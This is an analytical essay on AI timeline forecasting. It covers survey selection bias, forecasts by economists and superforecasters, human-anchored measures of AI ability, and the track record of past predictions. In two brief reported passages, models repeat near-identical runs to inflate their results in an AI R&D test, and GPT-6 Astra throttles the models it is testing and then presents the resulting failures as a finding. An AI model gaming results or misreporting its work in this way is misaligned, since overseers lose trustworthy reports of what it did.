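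People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, and may also be more eager to answer questions about it. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, raised this concern about Müller and Bostrom's poll. Only 29 of its 170 respondents came from the list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, and AGI researchers were the group most eager to reply. In a 2018 survey described in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at two general AI conferences. The AI Futures Project's survey was open to anyone online, and who took part probably had a large effect on its median of 2030 for human-level AI.

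It is harder to tell whether optimism also affects who enters AI research in general. If optimists join and experience makes them more cautious, people who have been in the field longer should give later dates. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field, but the groups they compared had only 36 to 65 people, so they could have missed a moderate difference. Experts expect faster progress than the public does, but that may be because they know more about AI.

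Only 15% of the researchers surveyed responded, so the results could be biased if the other 85% hold different views. To check, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on samples of both groups. Researchers from industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average. Most such characteristics had no significant association with HLMI dates. One exception was that respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. People with these degrees were somewhat less likely to reply. They made up 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and should have made up about 46%, so correcting for this would move the average date earlier by less than a year.

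This check can't detect people who stayed away because of their opinions. A very small informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that such people might make up about 10% of non-respondents. Even if all of them saw no chance of HLMI by 2047, and everyone else agreed with the respondents on average, the combined probability for that year would fall only from 50% to 46%. Non-response would have to be much more strongly related to opinion to change the result as much as the wording did.

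Published forecasts have a worse selection problem than surveys, because there is no list of people who could have published one and didn't. Someone who expects machines to overtake humans in three years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects an ordinary decade. The media can add another bias by choosing which results to report. Grace and colleagues gave their HLMI and FAOL results equal prominence, but Adamczewski found evidence that the much earlier HLMI date received far more coverage.

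### Economists, AI professionals and superforecasters

If striking views are more likely to be published, a survey of a whole profession should find more moderate ones. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed a final sample of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected only a small decline in the share of people in the labour force by 2030, in line with an ageing population. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had suggested that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

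Participants were given slow, moderate and rapid scenarios like those in the LEAP survey. They estimated the probability that a panel of experts would choose each one, not the share of votes it would receive. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0% on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The AI professionals also considered it the least likely of the three, and the middle half of them gave it between 5% and 20%.

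The groups differed more about what rapid progress would do to the economy. These are their median forecasts for annual growth in American GDP from 2045 to 2049:

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI professionals | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Participants gave both the probability of each scenario and the growth they would expect in it, so Karger and colleagues could compare two sources of disagreement. Disagreement among experts came more from different views about the economic effects of very capable AI than from different views about how soon it would arrive.

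Suppose two people expect rapid progress to add one percentage point to growth, but one thinks rapid progress has a 5% chance and the other 20%. Their growth forecasts will differ by only 0.15 points. If they instead agree on a 14% chance, but one expects growth of 2.5% after rapid progress and the other 7%, their forecasts will differ by 0.63 points. An economist's forecast that growth will be ordinary is therefore poor evidence that the economist expects AGI to arrive late.

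Forecasts varied more within the groups than between them, so a person's profession predicts little about their forecast. Economists, superforecasters and the public gave the slow scenario average probabilities from 38.6% to 45%. Among the AI professionals alone, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 16.5% to 60%.

Participants gave this study much more thought than those in the 2023 survey gave theirs, but the response rate was much lower. The study took about eight hours to complete, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited (3%) finished it. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited, and only two came from the study's list of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for experience and continent, which had little effect on the main results. The weighting can't correct for any greater interest in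 AI among people willing to spend eight hours on the study.

Superforecasters responded at a much higher rate, with 38 of 54 completing the study. They gave slow progress more weight than the economists did, but a few months later LEAP's superforecasters gave earlier dates than its experts for both AGI and the eight-hour time horizon. The two surveys had different participants and questions, but their results give no reason to assume that superforecasters are always the more cautious group.

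## Human ability as the measure of machine ability

HLMI, FAOL and most definitions of AGI set their thresholds by what people can do. That makes sense if we want to know when machines could replace workers. It is riskier to use people to predict how machines will get there, which forecasters do through four anthropocentric assumptions:

- Whatever is hard for people is hard for machines.
- Progress naturally slows or stops around human level.
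- A machine has to reach a skill the way people do.
- The human brain shows how much computation a machine needs.

None of these holds as a general rule, and the errors they cause can make a forecast date too early or too late.

### What people find hard

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless because evolution has refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and we are bad at it. How hard a task feels to us is therefore a poor guide to how much work it takes.

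But the paradox rests on striking examples. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, surprise nobody, so people rarely mention them. A fair test would take a broad sample of tasks and measure how hard each one is for people and for AI.

METR's tasks come close to this for software, because the time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that human time predicts difficulty well across the suite, except for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, where the relationship is flat. Human time predicts difficulty much less well in other kinds of work. When METR tried the same analysis on tasks about understanding videos, human time had only a low correlation with AI's success, and Mertens and colleagues (2026) found it a weak predictor across a broad range of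 economically relevant tasks.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 why it might work for software. If an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute of human work, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis shows that this can't be the whole story. METR gives each agent several attempts at each task, and if the mistakes were random, the attempts would often turn out differently. A model with independent attempts predicts that all of an agent's attempts at a task will agree about 60% of the time. In fact they agreed 83% of the time. An agent can reliably do some hour-long tasks and consistently fails others, and the human time doesn't tell us which.

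The human times are also rough. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead. For the rest, it averages only successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. If horizons double every four months, that increase equals about two months of progress.

By 2026 the gaps in AI's abilities no longer followed Moravec's distinction between thinking and moving. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, yet in METR's November tests models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Judging arguments is hardly an older skill in evolutionary terms than proving theorems, so evolutionary age does not explain this gap well. A better explanation is that a program can check answers in mathematics and coding, which makes reinforcement learning effective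 there. Developers find it harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. How a machine could get feedback on a task is therefore a more useful guide to when AI will master it than how clever a person has to be to do it.

This unevenness makes it hard to say whether AI has reached "human level". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

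### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky has long argued that people picture intelligence as a scale with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. All human brains have nearly the same design, so the two would be almost in the same place on a scale that also included mice and chimpanzees. An AI that improved steadily would pass from one to the other very quickly. Nick Bostrom made the same argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), comparing AI to a train that probably won't stop at the human station.

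AI Impacts looked at how long machines took to cross the range of human ability. Chess programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best players, and Go programs took more than 30. Image recognition software was much faster. Two people labelled ImageNet pictures by hand, and the one with more practice got about 5% wrong while the other got 12% wrong. Software went from 12% to about 5% between 2013 and 2015.

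The slow crossings in chess and Go are compatible with Yudkowsky's claim about brains. A chess champion differs from a beginner mainly in having practised for many thousands of hours, so the range of human chess skill mostly reflects training. How long a crossing takes also depends on how fast the technology is improving. If hardware doubled every 18 months, 49 years brought chess programs about 33 doublings, or seven billion times as much computation for the same money. Effective compute growing 13-fold a year, as METR estimates for recent AI, would increase by the same factor in about nine years. This comparison is rough because it leaves out better chess algorithms and compares the computation used to play a game with that used to train a model.

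However, AI Impacts' figures show that a machine can take decades to get from poor human performance to the best, even if all human brains are nearly alike. Forecasters therefore can't infer from a narrow range of human ability that machines will cross it quickly. Some crossings are much faster. In mathematics, AI went from failing most high-school contest problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. These times vary too much for us to add a standard delay to a forecast.

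Human level also shows little sign of being a natural stopping point for machines. The best chess programs are now hundreds of rating points stronger than any person has ever been. One good reason to expect a slowdown near human level is that language models first learn by imitating human writing, and training by imitation alone doesn't directly reward a model for doing better than its examples. But that limit comes from the training data, and it weakens once a model can learn from having its answers checked instead. Where people can't easily check the answers, progress might still slow down around the level of those who supply the examples or grade the work.

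### Different routes to a skill

Forecasters who underestimate what AI can already do tend to expect the next milestone too late. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes how this underestimation happens. It distinguishes performance, which is how well a system does on a test, from competence, which is whether it can do well under ideal conditions. The two may differ, as when a knowledgeable student fails an exam because of nerves. People who test AI readily accept that a system can score well without being competent, but they rarely consider that a competent system can score badly.

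Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of treating every failure as proof that a system lacks the ability under test, when something else may have caused the failure. In one case they discuss, researchers found that people did better than language models at grammar in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

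A model may also fail a test because the test requires an unrelated skill. Language models did well at analogies between strings of letters, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code.

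Sometimes a model fails only because it needs more computation. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its internal calculations before it answers, without writing anything down. On a question about why someone making lamps from glow sticks needed larger jars, it gave the wrong answer after a few repetitions and the right one after more. Models can also fail because of interference inside the network. Small models that learn addition on a clock face can develop a method that works for every case, but their test scores stay low until further training removes the memorised answers that interfere with it.

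The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a success because the machine achieved it differently from a person. Suppose a model learns a general method of addition that no human uses. Millière and Rathkopf argue that it can add, because its method works on new numbers, whereas a model that looks up memorised sums cannot add. A real example is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 without studying any human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

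Millière and Rathkopf accept people as a starting point for deciding what to look for, but they don't require a machine to resemble people before we credit it with an ability. They would therefore only partly accept the objection that people are the right standard because human thought is our only certain example of thinking with language and models learn from human text.

Such requirements can also narrow what researchers try. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, examined hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms for language models were common and becoming more so. One assumption they question is that models have to reason in natural language. Geiping's model is a counterexample, because it does its extra computation without words. A forecaster who held that assumption would have overlooked a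 possible source of progress.

The competence argument is of limited use in forecasting because it can be used to excuse almost any failure. If an employer's work involves counting, a model that can't count can't do it, whatever its hidden competence. Hidden competence matters more for predicting how soon the model might stop failing. A missing ability may take years of research to develop, but if the model already has the ability, a code tool or a larger computing budget can remove the obstacle to using it within weeks. Forecasters can test for hidden competence by changing the conditions and seeing whether the failure goes away.

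### The brain as a measure of computation

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's forecast, which estimated the computation needed for AGI mainly from the human brain. His main argument was that brains and computers use resources so differently that matching one quantity tells us very little. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would have forecast AGI for the year a computer first ran on 20 watts. The computation needed depends on the algorithm, and nobody knew which algorithm would work. He suspected that 2050 was too late a date for AGI, because a new approach could need far less computation than any of Cotra's estimates.

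Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, replied that he used the biological anchors to put rough bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it. This use is more defensible. The brain is proof that some process can produce human intelligence with a brain's worth of computation, so the computation required is not impossibly large. But we can't infer from this when people will find a process as efficient.

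Muehlhauser had made a similar objection in 2016. Most AI scientists he had spoken to thought that software would slow progress more than hardware would. For example, he said computers had probably long matched a honeybee's brain in computing power, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that looks after itself outdoors, finds its own energy and works with others to build a home. By one method, computing power equal to a human brain already cost about $3 an hour. Another method put the key date between 2042 and 2087.

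We can now check the simplest version of the idea. Joseph Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain. At that rate, a person uses about 10²⁴ operations in their first thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly 20 times as many, yet GPT-4's time horizon was only four minutes. A human lifetime's worth of computation was therefore nowhere near enough with the algorithms of 2023.

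Cotra had expected this and gave the lifetime estimate only 5% of the weight. Her other estimates were much higher, so GPT-4 doesn't contradict them. But together the estimates cover so many orders of magnitude that they fit almost any outcome, which makes the method hard to test.

Cotra's largest error was underestimating the speed of algorithmic progress, rather than anything she assumed about the brain. Yudkowsky was right that better algorithms would make her forecast too late, but estimates of effective compute have since improved because researchers measured trends, not because of his argument about brains.

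### AI researchers on their own job

The 2016 survey asked when machines could do four occupations. The table from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the median answers in years from 2016, grouped by where respondents took their undergraduate degrees. Every group put AI researcher last, by a wide margin.

| Occupation | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
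| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |
| All occupations | 131 | 169 | 104 |

Researchers may overrate their own work. *The AI Effect* (Santoro and Monin, 2023) reports an experiment that makes this more plausible. People who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes, such as having morals or a personality, as more essential to being human than other participants did. If people redefine what is special about humans whenever machines improve, they might also keep pushing back their forecasts of when the last human job will be automated.

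But the experiment measured opinions about human nature, not forecast dates. No published experiment seems to show that these opinions affect when people expect AI to reach a milestone. A survey could test this by randomly assigning some respondents to read the same kind of article before asking them all for a date. Even then, reading about rapid progress might itself lead people to expect earlier dates, which would hide any effect in the other direction.

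The ranking has other possible explanations. People know the hard parts of their own jobs better than those of other people's, so surgeons might put surgery last. Surveying surgeons and AI researchers about both jobs would show whether each group ranks its own later. Researchers may also have reasoned that somebody has to keep working on AI until it can do everything else.

That last idea fits badly with the rest of the table. If AI could do AI research, it should speed up the automation of everything else, but the European and North American respondents put full automation 45 to 50 years after the automation of AI research. The median respondent also saw only a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of HLMI. Respondents with Asian degrees put full automation five years before the automation of AI research, which is impossible because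 AI research is one of the occupations. Respondents probably gave some of these dates little thought, biased or not.

Finally, AI research may be hard to automate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. Sol's method achieved at most 15% of the paper's gains, adjusted for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs so that chance would make their results look better. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training did better, but still couldn't match it.

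This supports the researchers' view that their work is difficult, but the 15% makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the comparison was with a single published success. Most human researchers probably would not have matched it with the same budget. A fairer test would also give the task to several human teams. By August 2026, however, AI was doing 26% of the research and development at Anthropic with only high-level supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that the job would be safe until about 2100.

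### High scores on human tests

The opposite error is to assume that a machine that does well on a difficult test can do everything a person with the same score could do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. A person with these results could probably also plan a small research project or copy the style of a chart.

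Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and marked the results against the standard it sets for employees. The October round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements it met may have been the easy ones, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

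In a trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the output of the models it was testing so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but put so much into one chart that it was hard to read, while a human designer made a simple one.

In November, Hong reported results for newer models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

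No model passed any task partly because of how Epoch AI chooses the tasks. Epoch AI had already dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and now partly automates that step. If it removes each task that AI masters, the number of tasks passed will stay at zero even as AI takes over more of the work. The average score, or a count that includes the tasks AI has already mastered, would be more useful for forecasting.

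Low pass rates can also rise quickly, because a piece of work passes only if it meets every requirement. With ten independent requirements, raising the success rate on each from 65% to 82% raises the share of fully acceptable work from 1% to 14%. The Remote Labor Index, in which people judge AI's work on real freelance projects, shows a similar rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects when the index came out and 15.8% by July 2026, partly because newer models had better supporting software.

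Benchmarks overstate competence. Hong and colleagues point out that designers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do and choose tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers train their models for the test. Sarma and colleagues add that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years and that test questions end up in training data. A forecaster who uses such a benchmark as the endpoint will predict too early a date for AI that can do real work. Most forecasters don't explain how they got from test scores to a date, so it is unknown how often this has distorted published forecasts.

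### A definition of AGI from intelligence testing

One response to uneven abilities is to test all of them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and each counts for up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

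OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart, so the score rose by about one percentage point a month. At that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029. That extrapolation assumes progress in storing new long-term memories, on which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. Perfect scores on the other nine abilities would bring the total to only 90%.

The average is also a poor guide to how much work a model can do. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article noted that GPT-5, which scores 57–58%, could do only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects. The reader added that a version of the score that penalises uneven profiles gives GPT-5 about 24%. A geometric mean would give it zero, because it multiplies the ten scores together and at least one of them is zero. The right choice depends on whether strengths in one ability can make up for weaknesses in another, which varies from job to job.

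A deeper problem with borrowing this theory of human intelligence is that psychologists built it largely by studying which test scores rise and fall together among people. Someone who is good at one mental task tends to be fairly good at others, so a short test can predict a great deal about a person. There is no reason to expect the same pattern in machines. The method also finds only abilities on which people differ, so it could miss an ability that every healthy adult has and an AI lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing long-term memory separately, and their ten scores are more informative than the total.

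### Scales without a human unit

Researchers can also measure progress without comparing machines to people. Epoch AI's indices, for example, estimate each test's difficulty and each AI's ability from the test results alone. Nguyen and Fithian used a version of this method that also used human times to help estimate difficulty. Once put on the same scale, the resulting abilities were almost identical to METR's time horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were. METR's chart therefore seems to track a general ability at software tasks. Expressing that ability in minutes and hours makes it easier to understand, but the conversion may not be accurate.

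The Epoch Capabilities Index has no human unit, so it can combine tests that have no human timings and show uneven abilities without anyone having to decide which are "superhuman". Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. At the index's recent pace, the six-point gap between Astra's scores equals about five months of progress.

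The drawback is that no score on the index corresponds to HLMI, so a forecaster who needs a target has to decide which score would be enough, usually by imagining what a model with that score could do compared with a person. The AI Futures Project's revenue method avoids a direct comparison by using what customers would pay, although that depends partly on the cost of hiring people instead.

Some forecasting targets can be defined without comparing machines to humans. A forecaster interested in the feedback from AI to AI research could ask when AI systems, working alone on a fixed number of chips, will double the efficiency of training within a year. It wouldn't matter whether the systems thought like human researchers or could pass for them. A forecast of when HLMI will arrive can't avoid the comparison, because HLMI is defined by it.

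## How past forecasts of AI turned out

Many of the dates that people in the twentieth century gave for human-level AI have passed without it. Since 2022 the opposite error has been more common, and AI has reached test scores and mathematical results years before most forecasters expected.

### Published dates since 1950

In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 63 people working in or around AI on when machines would match an adult human. Armstrong's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that nobody chose five years, one person chose ten, 16 chose twenty, 20 chose fifty and 26 chose more than fifty. So 37 of the 63 gave a date that had passed by 2023 without such a machine, though the 20 who chose fifty years could still prove to have been only slightly early.

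People who published predictions on their own initiative tended to be bolder. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of any range given. About a third of the predictions (21 of 62 by experts and 13 of 33 by non-experts) put AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no special skill, and that recent predictions might suffer from the same errors as the failed ones.

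They found little support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the database didn't record who was an expert. The 62 "experts" were apparently the entries labelled "expert authority", a label for how someone had justified a date. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and several others therefore appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictor's field:

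| Predictors | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The preference for dates about twenty years away therefore remained, but it was strongest among AGI researchers and futurists. The groups are very small. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts (2015) counted 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and six futurists.

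Repeatedly predicting that human-level AI is twenty years away doesn't prove bias, because a consistent forecaster could do so for decades. If human-level AI has a 3.5% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date is always about twenty years off. However, at that rate the chance of sixty years passing without it is only one in eight, so a forecaster who started with a 3.5% annual chance in 1950 should have lowered that estimate considerably by 2010.

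The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed had failed, however good its reasoning. A prediction made in 1970 that AI would take sixty years could not yet have failed, so the list of failures could only include predictions of shorter waits.

AI Impacts found better evidence of early optimism in its edited version of the database. The predicted waits in the six earliest predictions were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. AI Impacts also compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys' median dates were roughly a decade later. About half the surveys showed no clear difference, so the gap is a rough estimate, but Michie's poll is consistent with it.

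### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a much cleaner test because its questions had fixed dates and its participants gave probabilities. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

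By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
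| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

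The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the AI results alone are not enough to conclude that expertise beats general forecasting skill.

Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat trend extension. These results cover all 38 questions, so they don't show how well either rule would have done on AI alone.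 A forecast of no change would have done badly on the four AI outcomes in the table.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risks, so the results can't settle the groups' disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a median forecast of 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts in the field, though only nine of those experts answered the question.

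### Milestones from the researcher surveys

The 2016 survey of AI researchers also asked when 32 narrower tasks would become feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do the task within a year if it tried. Levermore (2023) checked the median answers in February 2023. Going by those answers, laboratories could have completed about nine of the tasks by then, and Levermore judged that AI had completed ten.

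That near-perfect total hides errors in both directions:

| Task | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3 and 5.5 | Yes |
| Beat people at the game Angry Birds | 2, 4 and 6 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2, 5.5 and 10 | No |
| Write good code in the language Python | 3, 10 and 20 | Yes |
| Transcribe speech as well as people | 5, 10 and 20 | Yes |
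| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 10, 50 and 90 | No |

Levermore graded the researchers' forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and the researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it 1.5 times sooner. Levermore takes this as modest evidence that their forecasts are useful.

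The evidence is weaker than those comparisons make it look. Nine out of 32 is 28%, and someone who gave every task a 28% chance would have scored 0.22. The researchers were right about the overall pace, but their knowledge of individual tasks improved the score very little. But Levermore rounded their probabilities down to the nearest one they had stated, which probably made the score worse. The check also came a month before OpenAI released GPT-4.

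The forecasts for mathematics in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues have since failed badly. Respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems fit for top journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one of those in September 2026. The survey counted a task as feasible once a laboratory could do it within a year, so this one became feasible by September 2025 at the latest, within about two years of the survey.

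The researchers' forecasts had not been getting closer to this result. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that more than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for such a problem. That is slightly later than the 2050 implied by the previous survey, although the answers may have been combined differently in the two surveys.

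### The panel's forecasts for 2026

In spring 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that AI would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reported medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. In May, before the survey closed, the record passed the public's median and came close to the other two.

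Those medians look like an extension of METR's older trend, though the panellists may have reached them some other way. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, a little over eight months before the end of the year. If it doubled every seven months, as in the older trend, it would reach 3.4 hours by then, and if it doubled every four months, as in the faster recent trend, it would reach 6.4. Todd, who is on the panel, had forecast six hours, and in October he considered that on track.

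Todd's other forecasts were often too low, though higher than most panellists'. He expected the best score on FrontierMath to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it was already 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

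He attributes many of his misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued on the new one.

### A Millennium Prize problem by 2040

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports experts' estimates, made in late 2025, of the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

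About a year later, two proofs appeared. The first resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid motion, and Quanta Magazine reported that the proof assistant Lean had confirmed it. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released the second, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) describes 17 million lines of Lean code that passed several independent checks. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

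In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of why insight is so hard to forecast. They took its age as a hint that a solution was probably not close.

The panel's question has no official answer yet because the Clay Mathematics Institute must first declare the problem solved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a qualifying outlet must publish the solution, two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. If AI only helped, five specialists would also have to agree that its part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced that part without AI.

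The Riemann proof is far from meeting these conditions. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge posted it on his own website in a formal language instead of writing a conventional paper. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that in December the institute called the proof historic but withheld the prize until mathematicians understand it. In September the institute had described Navier–Stokes as "apparently" settled, but MathWorld notes that the institute still lists the problem as active.

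The two-year wait made a "yes" by 2027 almost impossible, because somebody would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who had read the rules, gave it 2%. The median expert gave it 10%, which suggests that many panellists had not read the rules or were answering a looser question.

Under the rules, a 20% forecast for the end of 2030 means roughly a 20% chance that someone would publish a valid solution by the end of 2028. That is about 7% a year, so two proofs within about a year were a large surprise. Yet the 60% forecast for 2040 may well turn out to be on the right side of 50%, and the 2030 question could still resolve as "no" if journals or the institute are slow.

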